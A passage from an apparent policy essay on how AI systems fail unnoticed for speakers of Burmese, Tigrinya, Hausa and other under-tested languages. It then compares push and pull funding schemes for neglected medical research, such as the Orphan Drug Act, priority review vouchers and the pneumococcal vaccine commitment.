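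Facebook's checks for harmful posts barely covered Burmese. Reuters reported in August 2018 that only two people who spoke the language were reviewing problem posts for the company in early 2015. Software couldn't make up for the shortage of reviewers. Reuters found a post that urged people to kill every Rohingya they saw. Facebook's translation tool turned it into a remark about not having a rainbow in Myanmar, so a reviewer who relied on the translation would have left the post up.

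English-speaking testers would not have expected some of the difficulties. Most phones in Myanmar stored Burmese text in a local format called Zawgyi, while most software was designed for the international standard, Unicode. The same word could therefore reach Facebook's filters as two different strings of characters, and a filter that matched only one would miss the other.

Another problem was the word *kalar*, which people use as an insult for Muslims but which is also part of ordinary Burmese words, including those for chickpeas and chairs. When Facebook began removing posts with the insult in 2017, it also removed harmless ones, and the company admitted that it was having trouble enforcing the rule. A test translated from English would not include the insult or the ordinary words that contain it.

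Researchers and local groups had been warning Facebook about this failure since 2013. *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* counts at least fifteen warnings, and better tests would probably only have added another. The essay also says that Facebook "still did nothing", which is an overstatement, because the company had about 60 Burmese-speaking reviewers by mid-2018. But Facebook didn't publicly accept that it hadn't done enough until November 2018, by which time it had about 18 million users in Myanmar.

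### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google built an AI system that checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The system could have been very useful in Thailand, which has too few eye specialists to screen everyone with diabetes. Google and its Thai partners tested it in a 2019 study of about 25,000 photographs from some 7,500 Thai patients, and it found more of the cases that needed a specialist than human graders did. But the study used only photographs clear enough to grade.

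Beede, Baylor and colleagues at Google (2020) then watched nurses use the system in 11 Thai clinics and described what happened in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. The system rejected 21 per cent of the first 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Only two of the clinics had a room that staff could darken, and pupils stay small in a bright room, which makes the photographs dim. When the system rejected a photograph, the patient had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the eye looked healthy to the nurse. The clinics had to upload each photograph, so slow internet connections also held up the queue.

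None of this made the system less accurate on good photographs. The designers had set it to reject doubtful ones, which is sensible if patients can easily have another picture taken or see a specialist nearby. But a patient who would lose a day's wages to reach the hospital may not get examined at all after a rejection.

The researchers found these problems within months, far sooner than in the medical cases, because Google had sent people to watch. The company also published the results, though they were unflattering. Developers of general chatbots could send observers to a handful of the clinics that use their models, though few could cover every clinic.

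### Health messages that change meaning

Rachel Sibande, who works on AI for Africa at the Gates Foundation, gave an example from Malawi at a public meeting in February 2026 (transcript in dig.watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). When a pregnant woman's waters break, she should usually go to a clinic. In the local language, the words for "my waters have broken" literally mean "I have thrown away water". An advice service that translates her message word for word into English will treat it as a remark about housework and miss the emergency.

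Sibande presented this as what would happen if a model lacked the context, though people may well repeat it as something that happened. She didn't name a service or a patient. The closest documented case comes from PROMPTS, the text-message service for women in Africa, where existing software kept missing urgent messages written in a mix of languages. The team noticed because staff were reading the messages. A developer could test for this kind of failure cheaply by asking midwives in each country for fifty ways women describe labour, heavy bleeding or a baby that has stopped moving, and checking whether the service treats every one as urgent.

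A better-documented case involves Tigrinya, a language with about 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026), an article for the news site Rest of World, gives an example in which machine translation turned a sentence about a patient receiving intravenous antibiotics into one about "intravenous insecticides".

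The example matches a test by Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*. They used Google Translate to translate 1,000 English sentences, half into Tigrinya and half into Amharic. The sentences came from World Health Organization pages and the discharge notes a Boston hospital gives patients. Native speakers graded the translations, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked the grades.

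Some of the errors produced nonsense, which a patient would at least notice. Others read perfectly well:

- "Antibiotic" became "insecticide" in Tigrinya every time.
- An instruction to put no weight on a limb lost its negative and told the patient to put weight on it.
- "Amoxicillin" disappeared from a prescription, leaving only the instruction to take 500 milligrams twice a day.
- A warning to call the doctor after gaining 5 pounds became a warning about 5 kilograms, which is more than twice as much.

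The researchers tried two repairs that don't require access to the translation system. They had an AI model reword the English first and, separately, translated through Arabic, which is related to both languages. Each repair removed some errors and added new ones, but neither helped with antibiotics, because the system didn't have the right word for them.

Google Translate added Tigrinya in May 2022. The study appeared three and a half years later, and the article brought the error to a wider audience most of a year after that. The test deliberately included sentences likely to go wrong, so it doesn't show how often the tool makes such mistakes. It also doesn't show that anyone was harmed. But doctors use such tools with patients when no interpreter is available. Jue, a physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, separately found that both Google Translate and ChatGPT produced nonsense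 and invented words when they translated discharge instructions into Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali.

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (July 2026) compared six newer AI models' medical answers in English and Hausa. Averaged over the models, answers about sickle cell disease scored highest of any subject in English and lowest in Hausa. A developer who used the English scores to decide which subjects most needed checking would have ranked it last. Hausa speakers are especially likely to ask about sickle cell disease because West Africa has more of it than almost anywhere else.

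Some of the models also answered in an unrelated African language instead of Hausa. An English test can't reveal this failure, and an automated grader that translates every answer into English before marking it could miss it too. The strongest model did almost as well in Hausa as in English. The harmful answers came from models small enough to run on a clinic's own computer, the kind a clinic with a poor internet connection is most likely to need.

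### Why recorded failures are too few

For a failure to enter the public record, somebody has to notice it, trace it to the AI system and tell someone who will write it down:

recorded failures = failures × share noticed × share traced to the system × share reported × share that a database picks up

Suppose an AI system harms 1,000 people in each of two markets (these figures are invented). In market A, people notice half of the failures, trace 40 per cent of those to the system and report 10 per cent of the ones they trace, and half of the reports enter a database. That leaves 10 recorded cases. In market B, the shares are 20, 20, 2 and 25 per cent, so the expected number of recorded cases is 0.2. On average, the database would contain fifty times as many cases from market A, although the system harmed the same number of people in both markets.

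Each share is likely to be lower where few people test AI. Patients can't notice a wrong answer if they have no doctor to correct it, and they are less likely to notice errors that make sense. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) gives two examples from Google's Gemini model. Gemini translated a Dinka sentence about a patient's history of diabetes as "What is the name you have been given in the sugar?" Anyone would see that something had gone wrong. It translated a Kanuri sentence into good English that said Turkey was sending ventilators to Spain. The original meant the opposite, but someone reading the English would have no reason to complain.

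Incident databases depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, has an entry on hate speech in Ethiopian languages that consists of a news article, Rest of World's *AI moderation is no match for hate speech in Ethiopian languages* (2023). If no reporter had taken an interest in Amharic, the database would probably have had no entry on the problem. Costa Rica's science minister said at a recent international meeting that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about its risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*.

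Good figures on where recorded AI incidents come from are hard to find, and a simple count by country would reflect news coverage as much as AI failures. AI incident databases also don't record how many people use each system in each language, so nobody can turn their entries into failure rates. Medicine has the same problem, even with official systems for reporting side effects. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that, in the typical study, 94 per cent of side effects went unreported. Aagaard and colleagues (2012) compared reports from around the world and found that rich countries sent up to 613 per million people a year, while no low-income country sent more than 21. Lower medicine use in poor countries is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

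A developer that takes an absence of complaints as a sign of safety will decide not to test. In the economic model, a developer builds a test only if p, the chance of an unknown failure, is high enough. Suppose p starts at 10 per cent in both of the invented markets, and a year passes without a recorded case in either. A real failure in market A would have produced about 10 recorded cases, so the developer can be almost certain that market A has no such failure. A real failure in market B would leave no record 82 per cent of the time, so p should fall only to 8.3 per cent. If the developer treats the lack of recorded cases in market B as it does in market A, it will put p close to zero and never pay for a test that could reveal a failure.

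Developers can check this by counting complaints per million conversations in each language. If a model does worse in Hausa than in English when native speakers test it, but Hausa speakers complain less often, complaints are a poor guide to where it fails.

The failures that people found late are only a sample of those that exist, and not a random one. Oximeters and zolpidem left evidence that researchers could check against a blood test. Nobody takes a blood sample from a farmer who has received bad advice about his crops. Ecologists have a way to estimate what they haven't seen, by comparing two separate searches:

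total ≈ (number found by the first search × number found by the second) ÷ number found by both

If journalists found 20 failures in a language, testers found 30, and 6 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100. The two lists contain 44 different failures, so 56 would still be unknown. The method assumes that the searches are independent, but journalists and testers tend to look at the same popular products and languages, so the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low.

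### The known classes of failure

One class of failures in the table below arises from local institutions. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about how they use language models in law, education and journalism. Where institutions are already stretched, people have begun to use the models in place of lawyers, teachers and journalists, while users in richer countries tend to be more cautious. A mistake about a filing deadline is a nuisance if a lawyer checks the draft, but it can lose the case for someone who has no lawyer. A test that marks only the answer would give the mistake the same score in both cases.

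The other is failures caused by infrastructure, as in the Thai clinics. *The AI That Still Does Not Know How to Listen* (González Senosiain, 2026) cites a speaker at a summit in Accra who says that language technology in Ghana is a problem of voice, not text. Much of today's AI is designed for people who read, write and stay connected. A model that passes every written test may still give a wrong answer to someone speaking over a bad line in a noisy market.

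The last column of the table is partly inference, since few of the organisations involved have explained why they didn't run the test.

| Cause | Example | Test that would have found it | Why nobody had reason to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on too narrow a group | Pulse oximeters that read too high on dark skin | Comparison with blood samples, split by skin colour, at low oxygen levels | Hospitals couldn't see the error when they chose a device, and regulators didn't insist |
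| An inherited trait that makes a treatment dangerous | Lapdap and G6PD deficiency | Blood tests for every patient in the second week, split by enzyme status | The trial's main purpose was to show that the drug cured malaria |
| The right group but the wrong outcome | Zolpidem and driving the next morning | A morning driving test, split by sex | Companies sold the drug on how well it made people sleep |
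| Missing specialist vocabulary | "Antibiotic" translated as "insecticide" in Tigrinya | A doctor's check of a few hundred medical terms | The tool is free and general, and its Tigrinya users bring in little money |
| Idioms taken literally | "Thrown away water" for the start of labour (hypothetical) | Messages written by mothers and graded by midwives | Developers test mostly in English, where the phrase doesn't occur |
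| Confusion between languages | Answers in another African language when the user wrote in Hausa | A speaker's check of which language each answer is in | The failure can't occur in English |
| A harm with no English counterpart | *Kalar* as an insult and as part of "chickpea" | A native-authored test with hateful and harmless uses of the word | Facebook had few Burmese-speaking staff and faced little legal risk in Myanmar |
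| Local infrastructure | Rejected eye photographs in Thai clinics | A few days in ordinary clinics, with their own rooms, staff and internet | Accuracy studies needed only clear photographs |
| Local institutions | A language model in place of a lawyer | The whole task under local law, with no professional to check the result | The client bears the loss, and the developer may never hear of it |

Some harms don't fit neatly into any row. At the meeting where Sibande spoke, Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, described a farming service that gives women advice in a male-sounding voice. She said such a voice can make matters worse where violence against women is common and people distrust outsiders, and that she had seen something similar happen with an internet project. This can happen even when the advice is correct. Nobody had asked the women, the only people who could have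 told the designers about the problem.

Nurses, midwives and ordinary speakers of the language could have designed many of these tests, and they were easy to find. Most of the AI tests in the table would have taken them days or weeks. Extra English prompts would have missed the failures in Tigrinya, Hausa and Burmese, because those failures don't exist in English. But tests help only if someone has to act on the results. Amir Banifatemi, who is in charge of responsible AI at the technology company Cognizant, told the same meeting that "there is no penalty of not being safe", and that companies won't pay enough attention to safety until it appears in their costs.

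## Payments for neglected medical research and what they achieved

For more than forty years, governments and charities have paid for work on diseases that would otherwise bring companies too little money. Most of their schemes change a calculation that a company makes before it starts a project. In simplified form, the company goes ahead if

q × (V + R) > C − S

where q is the chance that the project works, V is the profit from selling the product, R is any extra reward for success, C is the cost of the research, and S is the part of that cost that someone else pays whether or not the project works. When patients are few or poor, V is usually small and the company stays away. Push funding, such as a grant, raises S. Pull funding raises R, as a prize does, or V, as a period of exclusive sales does.

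### Who bears the risk

Suppose a vaccine would cost $100 million to develop, has a one in five chance of working, and would earn no profit from sales. A push funder pays the $100 million in advance and will probably get nothing. A pull funder pays only if the vaccine works, but has to offer at least $500 million, because a fifth of that is $100 million. At that minimum, both funders pay an average of $100 million per attempt. In practice the reward has to be larger, since the company waits years for its money and wants compensation for the risk.

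A push funder has to know which teams have a good chance of success, and researchers usually know more about that than the funder does. The funder also has to trust them to work on what it paid for. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) points out that a company can claim a subsidy for one project and put its effort into a more profitable one.

A pull funder can leave the choice of method to the companies, but it has to describe the product and decide what it would be worth years before it exists. If the description is wrong, the funder may owe money for a vaccine that meets every technical requirement but that no health ministry wants. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, see requiring countries to pay a small part of the price as a safeguard, since they won't order a vaccine they have no use for.

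Companies also have to believe that the funder will pay as promised. Once a company has spent $300 million on a vaccine and a factory, it will accept any price above the cost of making the next dose, and buyers know this. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A company that expects buyers to force the price down won't build the factory, so a pull funder has to bind itself by contract before the company invests.

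### The US Orphan Drug Act

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 combines push and pull funding. It works in three steps:

1. A company asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to designate its drug as an orphan drug, with evidence that the disease affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States.
2. The company subtracts part of the cost of its clinical trials from its tax bill. This credit was 50 per cent until a 2017 law cut it to 25 per cent.
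3. If the FDA approves the drug, no competitor may sell the same drug for that use for seven years, even if it has no patent.

Congress originally reserved these benefits for drugs that couldn't recover their costs. That was hard to prove, and few companies responded, so in 1984 Congress switched to a limit on the number of patients, which is easier to establish. The limit applies regardless of price, so a drug with 5,000 patients at $300,000 each per year would bring in $1.5 billion a year and still qualify.

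The tax credits cost $2.3 billion in 2017 (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, *The Orphan Drug Act at 35*, 2019). BioCentury's *Tax reform bill cuts Orphan tax credit* (2017) reports a Treasury forecast that the cost would reach $15.3 billion by 2027. Congress expected to save $32.5 billion over ten years by halving the credit, according to RAPS, a professional society for drug regulation. Patients and insurers also pay when exclusive sales rights keep a cheaper copy off the market. This happens less often than it used to. Exclusive sales rights outlasted the patents on half of the orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, compared with 18 per cent of those approved from 2005 to 2014.

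Yin estimated that the law increased the yearly number of new trials for long-recognised rare diseases by 68 per cent. He compared rare diseases with uncommon ones that had slightly too many patients to qualify, before and after the law. US regulators approved 10 drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the law and 274 from 2006 to 2015, but advances in genetics and rising drug prices may also have contributed to that increase.

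The increase lasted only for the more common of these diseases. For the rarest, trials rose in the years just after 1983 and then fell back, probably because companies had finished developing drugs they had shelved as unprofitable. Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, explains that a tax credit lowers costs but doesn't raise revenue. Suppose trials cost $100 million. A 50 per cent credit cuts the cost to $50 million, so a drug expected to earn $60 million is worth testing, though it wouldn't be with a 25 per cent credit. A drug expected to earn $20 million isn't worth testing with either credit.

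#### Split diseases and unnecessary rewards

Companies can also qualify by dividing a common disease into smaller ones. Yin estimates that about a quarter of the trials the law generated were for such artificial subdivisions. At least a tenth of the law's apparent effect came from trials that companies would have run anyway under the name of the larger disease.

Some subdivisions are medically real, because patients with the same diagnosis can need different drugs. Yin looked for signs that would distinguish these from subdivisions made to obtain tax credits. Companies rarely subdivided diseases that were already rare, although better targeting would be useful there too. They ran many more trials for subdivisions of diseases with slightly over 200,000 patients. After approval, doctors prescribed these drugs far more often than the small approved group of patients could explain. All three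 patterns are more consistent with companies seeking tax credits than with companies seeking precise treatments. The medical case for subdividing diseases has become stronger since then, though. From 2009 to 2015, 16 per cent of orphan approvals were for groups that doctors could identify by a biological marker.

Bagley and colleagues ask whether the law now mostly rewards drugs that companies would have developed without it. In the insurance records they examined, orphan drugs' share of spending on brand-name drugs rose from 7.3 per cent in 1995–2005 to 20.6 per cent in 2006–2016. Of the 100 drugs with the highest US revenue in 2022, one in five were approved only for rare diseases, according to *US Spending on High-Revenue Rare Disease Drugs in 2022* (2025). In hindsight, drugs with sales like these hardly needed a subsidy, but companies have to decide on trials before they know whether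 a drug will work. Many orphan drugs are also valuable. Half of those approved in the United States were the first of their kind, a much higher rate than among other drugs. They include ivacaftor, which greatly improved the lives of people with certain forms of cystic fibrosis.

Drug developers and policy scholars quoted in BioCentury's *Not so bad* expected halving the orphan drug tax credit to reduce investment only slightly, because high prices and the orphan drug law's other benefits remained. Yang's (2022) master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction*, tentatively links the cut to fewer orphan drugs in development. These two sources are too little evidence to establish how much companies needed the credit.

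The law remains in force, but Congress has recently expanded some of its rewards and narrowed others. In July 2025 it exempted more orphan drugs from price negotiations with Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, as *Early Patterns in Second Orphan Drug Designations* describes. In February 2026 it limited the seven years of exclusive sales to the use the FDA has approved, overriding a court ruling that had extended them to the whole disease (JD Supra, *Congress Reauthorizes the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*). Companies are still working on diseases with no approved treatment, which made up nearly half of the rare diseases for which the FDA designated drugs in 2025, according to *Clinical Development Landscape and Characteristics of Rare Diseases in the U.S*.

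### Priority review vouchers

A priority review voucher is a non-cash government prize. A company that wins approval for a drug against a listed disease receives a voucher for faster review of a different drug. The voucher cuts the review time from the usual 12 months to about six, according to BioSpace's *Rare Pediatric Disease Vouchers Reauthorized, PBM Reform Funded*. The company can use the voucher or sell it.

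A voucher's value comes from earlier sales. If a company expects a new heart drug to earn $50 million a month, six extra months on the market are worth up to $300 million. Companies have paid between $67.5 million and $350 million for a voucher. The price depends on how many vouchers are for sale and how many companies have a profitable drug ready for review, not on how many people the original drug helps, so a company earns the same voucher for a medicine for 200 children as for one for 200 million people with malaria.

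Congress created vouchers for tropical diseases in 2007 and for rare childhood diseases in 2012. The childhood programme had awarded 63 vouchers for 47 diseases by early 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill*. Taxpayers pay no prize money, but when a company uses a voucher, FDA staff have to rush its application ahead of others, and insurers start paying for that drug sooner.

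The evidence that vouchers lead to new drugs is weak. Hwang, Bourgeois and Kesselheim (2019) compared drugs for rare childhood diseases with drugs that couldn't earn a voucher. They found no change in how many drugs started or completed clinical testing, although more moved from the first stage of trials to the second. The Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, found in 2020 that the few existing studies showed little or no effect. All seven companies it interviewed said that vouchers had played a part in their decisions, but companies that receive vouchers have a reason to say so.

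Vouchers have also gone to drugs that already existed. Miltefosine treats leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that can be fatal, and had been on sale in India since 2002. A Canadian company won US approval for it in 2014 and sold the voucher for $125 million. The rules didn't require the company to supply the drug to anyone, and medical charities complained that it remained expensive and hard to get. Congress responded in 2017 by requiring new clinical evidence for tropical disease vouchers, which addresses the awards for existing drugs but not the problems with price and supply. Defenders of the vouchers can point to moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness approved in 2018. A small non-profit company completed its development with money from investors who hoped to share in the proceeds of a voucher.

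The voucher programme for rare childhood diseases lapsed in December 2024. Congress revived it in February 2026 and extended it to September 2029, and the FDA awarded the first new voucher soon afterwards, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026). Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* reports that the same law orders the Government Accountability Office to study whether the vouchers work. Congress ordered this study after the programme had run for most of 14 years.

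### The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccine

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to top up the price of a product that companies do not yet supply. The best-known one was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Italy, the UK, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, including $635 million from Italy and $485 million from the UK. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, ran the scheme from 2009.

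Under the terms described in Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works*, a company promised to supply a share of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it got the same share of the $1.5 billion, paid as an extra $3.50 on each dose it sold until that money ran out.

In the first round, in 2010, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) each promised 30 million doses a year. That was 15 per cent of 200 million doses, so each company could earn 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, that money covered the first 64 million of the 300 million doses each company would supply over ten years.

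| | Doses | Top-up from the fund | Paid by Gavi and the country | Company receives per dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doses | 64 million | $3.50 | $3.50 | $7.00 |
| Remaining doses | 236 million | $0 | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| **Whole contract** | **300 million** | **$0.75 on average** | **$3.50** | **$4.25 on average** |

These figures use the original price ceiling, which later fell. The country itself contributed $0.20 a dose. The fund released money only as purchases went through, so slow orders delayed the top-ups.

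Each company's share of the fund depended on how many doses it promised, so a company that promised twice as many could earn twice as much. This gave companies a reason to build bigger factories. If the fund had instead paid $3.50 on every dose from a single supplier until the $1.5 billion ran out, after 429 million doses, a supplier with capacity for 30 million doses a year would have collected all the money in about 14 years. Doubling that capacity would have cut the time to about seven years without increasing the total.

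#### How much difference it made

Purchases rose from 7 million doses in 2010 to 161 million in 2019, and 60 of the 73 eligible countries introduced the pneumococcal vaccine, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines*. To estimate how much of this was due to the commitment, Kremer and colleagues compared the vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi supported in the same period without an advance commitment. They divided each vaccine's coverage in the eligible countries by its coverage worldwide, and found that the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years faster. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

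They then converted this into years of healthy life:

67 million children × 3 doses × 0.063 DALYs per dose ≈ 12.7 million DALYs

The whole $1.5 billion comes to about $120 for each of these DALYs, plus the ordinary price of the extra doses. That is very good value if the commitment caused the entire difference. But a comparison with only rotavirus vaccine can't establish that it did, because that vaccine had worse shortages and targets a different disease. Kremer and colleagues had also helped to design the commitment, and outside reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* called for further checks on their estimates.

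An independent evaluation for Gavi, *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), added two more vaccines to the comparison, and the pneumococcal vaccine spread faster than all three. The evaluators concluded that the commitment probably sped up the vaccine's introduction, but that demand might have been high anyway. Gavi had decided in 2006, before the commitment existed, to offer the vaccine. Pfizer and GSK invested about $500 million in extra capacity, but had planned at least some of it earlier.

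#### A product that was nearly finished

In *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objects that the donors chose a disease for which a vaccine had been on sale since 2000. Poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price. Newer versions that covered the strains common in those countries were already in late-stage trials. The evaluation for Gavi supports this criticism, since it found no evidence that the commitment sped up the development of new vaccines. The eligible countries made up only about 10 per cent of the world market by value, so the top-ups were unlikely to change a large company's research plans.

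Kremer and colleagues reply that most of the research on a nearly finished vaccine is done, but without a commitment companies will build too little capacity for poor countries. They also think a more distant target might have brought larger benefits, but say donors avoid such targets because companies with a product close to market lobby harder and politicians prefer results while they are still in office.

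Gavi claims that the pneumococcal vaccine reached poor countries a year after rich ones, compared with a typical delay of ten years. This is true only if the delay is measured from the introduction of the newer pneumococcal vaccines. The delay was about ten years if measured from 2000, when the first pneumococcal vaccine went on sale in the United States.

#### The price and the shortages

MSF also argues that the price was too high. Pfizer and GSK received 82 per cent of the fund and cut their prices by only about 15 per cent in a decade. When the Serum Institute of India finally entered the market in 2020, it charged $2 a dose.

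Kremer and colleagues answer that a donor can't know the lowest price a company will accept, and that refusal would cost lives. They calculate when it would have been right to offer $2 instead of $3.50. The lower price is better if

chance that companies refuse < 1.50h ÷ (0.063 − 3.55h)

where h is the number of DALYs that a dollar could save elsewhere. The saving on each dose is $1.50, and $3.55 is the donor's full cost per dose at the lower price, including delivery. If saving a DALY elsewhere costs $1,638, which was the average yearly income in the eligible countries, even a 2 per cent risk of refusal is too much. If it costs $150, a 25 per cent risk is acceptable, and at $100 the limit rises to 55 per cent. The argument for a generous price is therefore much weaker for a donor with other cheap ways to save lives, such as vaccines that already have plenty of supply. Kremer and colleagues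 also concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less, because both stayed when the price fell.

The promised doses arrived too slowly. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses from 2012 to 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries and left an estimated 26 million children born without access to it. MSF blames demand forecasts that were too low, whereas the evaluation for Gavi found them consistently too high. Both may be right about different years, since demand exceeded supply early in the scheme and fell short of expectations later. The scheme also left out many middle-income countries. Lower-income countries in the Americas that bought the vaccine outside the scheme paid $12 or more a dose.

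Usher (2020) reports in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* that two days after the Serum Institute signed its contract, the donors withdrew the rest of the money and put it into a fund for COVID-19 vaccines. The Serum Institute, which did most to lower the price, got 5 per cent of the original fund. It had also received substantial push funding to develop its vaccine, so the cheapest product didn't come from the pull scheme alone.

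The commitment closed in 2020, but supply contracts run until 2029. Gavi has since designed a similar scheme for manufacturers in Africa. It offers $10 million to $25 million for reaching a milestone, plus top-ups of $0.40 to $0.50 a dose. The fixed payment helps a new factory whose first sales may be small, which the pneumococcal scheme's per-dose top-ups could not do.

### Product development partnerships

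A product development partnership is a non-profit organisation that manages research on neglected diseases but doesn't do all of it in its own laboratories. Examples include the Medicines for Malaria Venture, the TB Alliance and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), all founded between 1999 and 2003.

The partnership raises money from governments and foundations, then describes the product that patients need, such as a pill that a village clinic can store without a refrigerator. It chooses several candidate drugs and pays universities, companies and hospitals to work on them. Companies often contribute chemicals, staff or factory space. When a candidate does badly, the partnership stops the project and moves its money to another candidate. Its contracts usually require the manufacturer to supply poor countries at an affordable price.

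This is push funding, so donors bear most of the risk of failure. The partnership reduces the usual problem of choosing the wrong team by employing specialists who can judge the science and end a project early. The Medicines for Malaria Venture was GSK's partner in developing the successor to the malaria pill Lapdap, and it still lost its investment when the trials showed how dangerous both drugs were for people with G6PD deficiency, a finding for which a pull funder would have paid nothing.

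DNDi estimated in 2019 that it could adapt or combine existing drugs for €4 million to €32 million, and develop a new one for €60 million to €190 million, including the cost of failures. Yin cites an industry estimate of $800 million per drug. These estimates aren't directly comparable, because the industry figure includes the cost of tying up money for years and DNDi's figures leave out much of what companies contribute for free.

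Several partnerships have produced medicines that no company would have developed for profit. DNDi and the drug company Sanofi developed fexinidazole, the first all-pill treatment for sleeping sickness, from a compound that its original developer had abandoned in the 1980s. Patients with advanced disease had previously needed infusions in hospital. The health charity PATH and the World Health Organization worked with the Serum Institute on a vaccine for the type of meningitis that caused Africa's largest epidemics. African health officials had said they could pay no more than 50 cents a dose, and the partners designed the vaccine to meet that price. After mass vaccination began in 2010, this type of meningitis almost disappeared from the region.

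Nobody has a controlled estimate of how many products the partnerships added, so the nearest substitute is a comparison over time. Trouiller and colleagues (2002) found that 16 of the 1,393 new drug substances marketed from 1975 to 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. Pedrique and colleagues (2013) found that 4 of the 336 approved from 2000 to 2011 were for neglected diseases. Both shares are about 1 per cent, though the two studies used different lists of diseases. Another 25 products for neglected diseases in the second period were new uses or new forms of known drugs, and some of these came from partnerships.

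The second count probably came too early to judge the partnerships' work on new substances, because a new drug often takes more than ten years to develop. Fexinidazole and pretomanid, the TB Alliance's drug for resistant tuberculosis, won approval only in 2018 and 2019. In 2025 Swiss regulators approved a malaria medicine for babies weighing under 5 kilograms, which Novartis had developed with the Medicines for Malaria Venture. Doctors had been treating these babies with drugs made for older children and guessing at the dose.

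The partnerships are vulnerable because they depend on a few donors, who also decide which diseases get a partnership. Funding was already falling when the United States closed its aid agency, which had supported several partnerships, in 2025. A company with an approved drug can fund itself from sales, but a partnership whose drugs sell at cost has to keep raising money.

### Products, knowledge and access

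People can lack a treatment because nobody has developed one, because nobody knows whether an existing one works for them, or because they can't get it. The payment schemes differed in which of these problems they reduced.

| Scheme | Gap it narrowed | Main gap it left |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan Drug Act | Missing products, mostly for the more common rare diseases | The rarest diseases, and patients who can't pay |
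| Priority review vouchers | Possibly missing products, on weak evidence | Supply to patients after approval |
| Pneumococcal commitment | Missing access in the poorest countries | New vaccines, and access in many middle-income countries |
| Product development partnerships | Missing products, and missing knowledge about patients in poor countries | Diseases without a committed donor |

The Orphan Drug Act depends on buyers who can pay high prices, so it would do little for a disease like malaria. No African or South American country had such a law at the time of Bagley and colleagues' review. The pneumococcal commitment worked where the Act could not because it also provided money to buy the vaccine. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds that the best terms depend heavily on how close the product is to completion, so a scheme that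 gets an existing vaccine to more children is a poor model for funding the invention of a new one.

Missing knowledge is the gap that most resembles untested AI, and the one that pull funding for products is least suited to close. A company that tests an orphan drug and finds that it harms patients keeps the tax credit for the trial but gets no exclusive sales. A company hoping for a voucher gets nothing for the same result. Someone who pays for safety tests needs the bad results at least as much as the good ones, so the payment has to cover the test or reward the discovery of a failure.

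## Rules and institutions that brought neglected groups into medical trials

Some American laws pay or require researchers to test drugs in groups that earlier trials neglected, namely children, women and minorities.

Such a law can have three effects: more members of the group take part in trials (enrolment), researchers work out results for that group alone (separate analysis), or someone acts on those results, for example by changing a dose (a changed decision). The main trial of the malaria pill Lapdap showed that enrolment doesn't guarantee the other two.

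### A reward and a requirement for children's studies

Historically, only about a quarter of the drugs on sale in the United States had enough data on children to support instructions for them on the label, according to Li, Eisenstein and colleagues (2007) in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*. In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to supply more, but they ran very few new studies. Congress added a reward in 1997, which works in three steps:

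1. The FDA sends a company a written request that describes the studies it wants.
2. The company accepts or declines.
3. If the company completes the studies as requested, the FDA gives it six more months of exclusive sales.

The extra months cover sales to adults too, which usually bring in most of the money. A company gets the extra months whether or not its studies find that the drug works in children, whereas rewards for new products go only to those that succeed.

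In 1998, the FDA issued a rule requiring companies to test new drugs on children, but a court struck it down in 2002 because Congress had never given the agency that power. Congress gave it that power in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe*. A company that applies to sell certain new drugs must now study them in children unless the FDA waives or postpones the studies.

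In 2007 Congress considered why it should reward companies for studies in children that the FDA could require. One reason is that the requirement covers only the illness named in the company's application, while the FDA can use the reward to request studies of a different childhood illness or of a drug that has been on sale for years.

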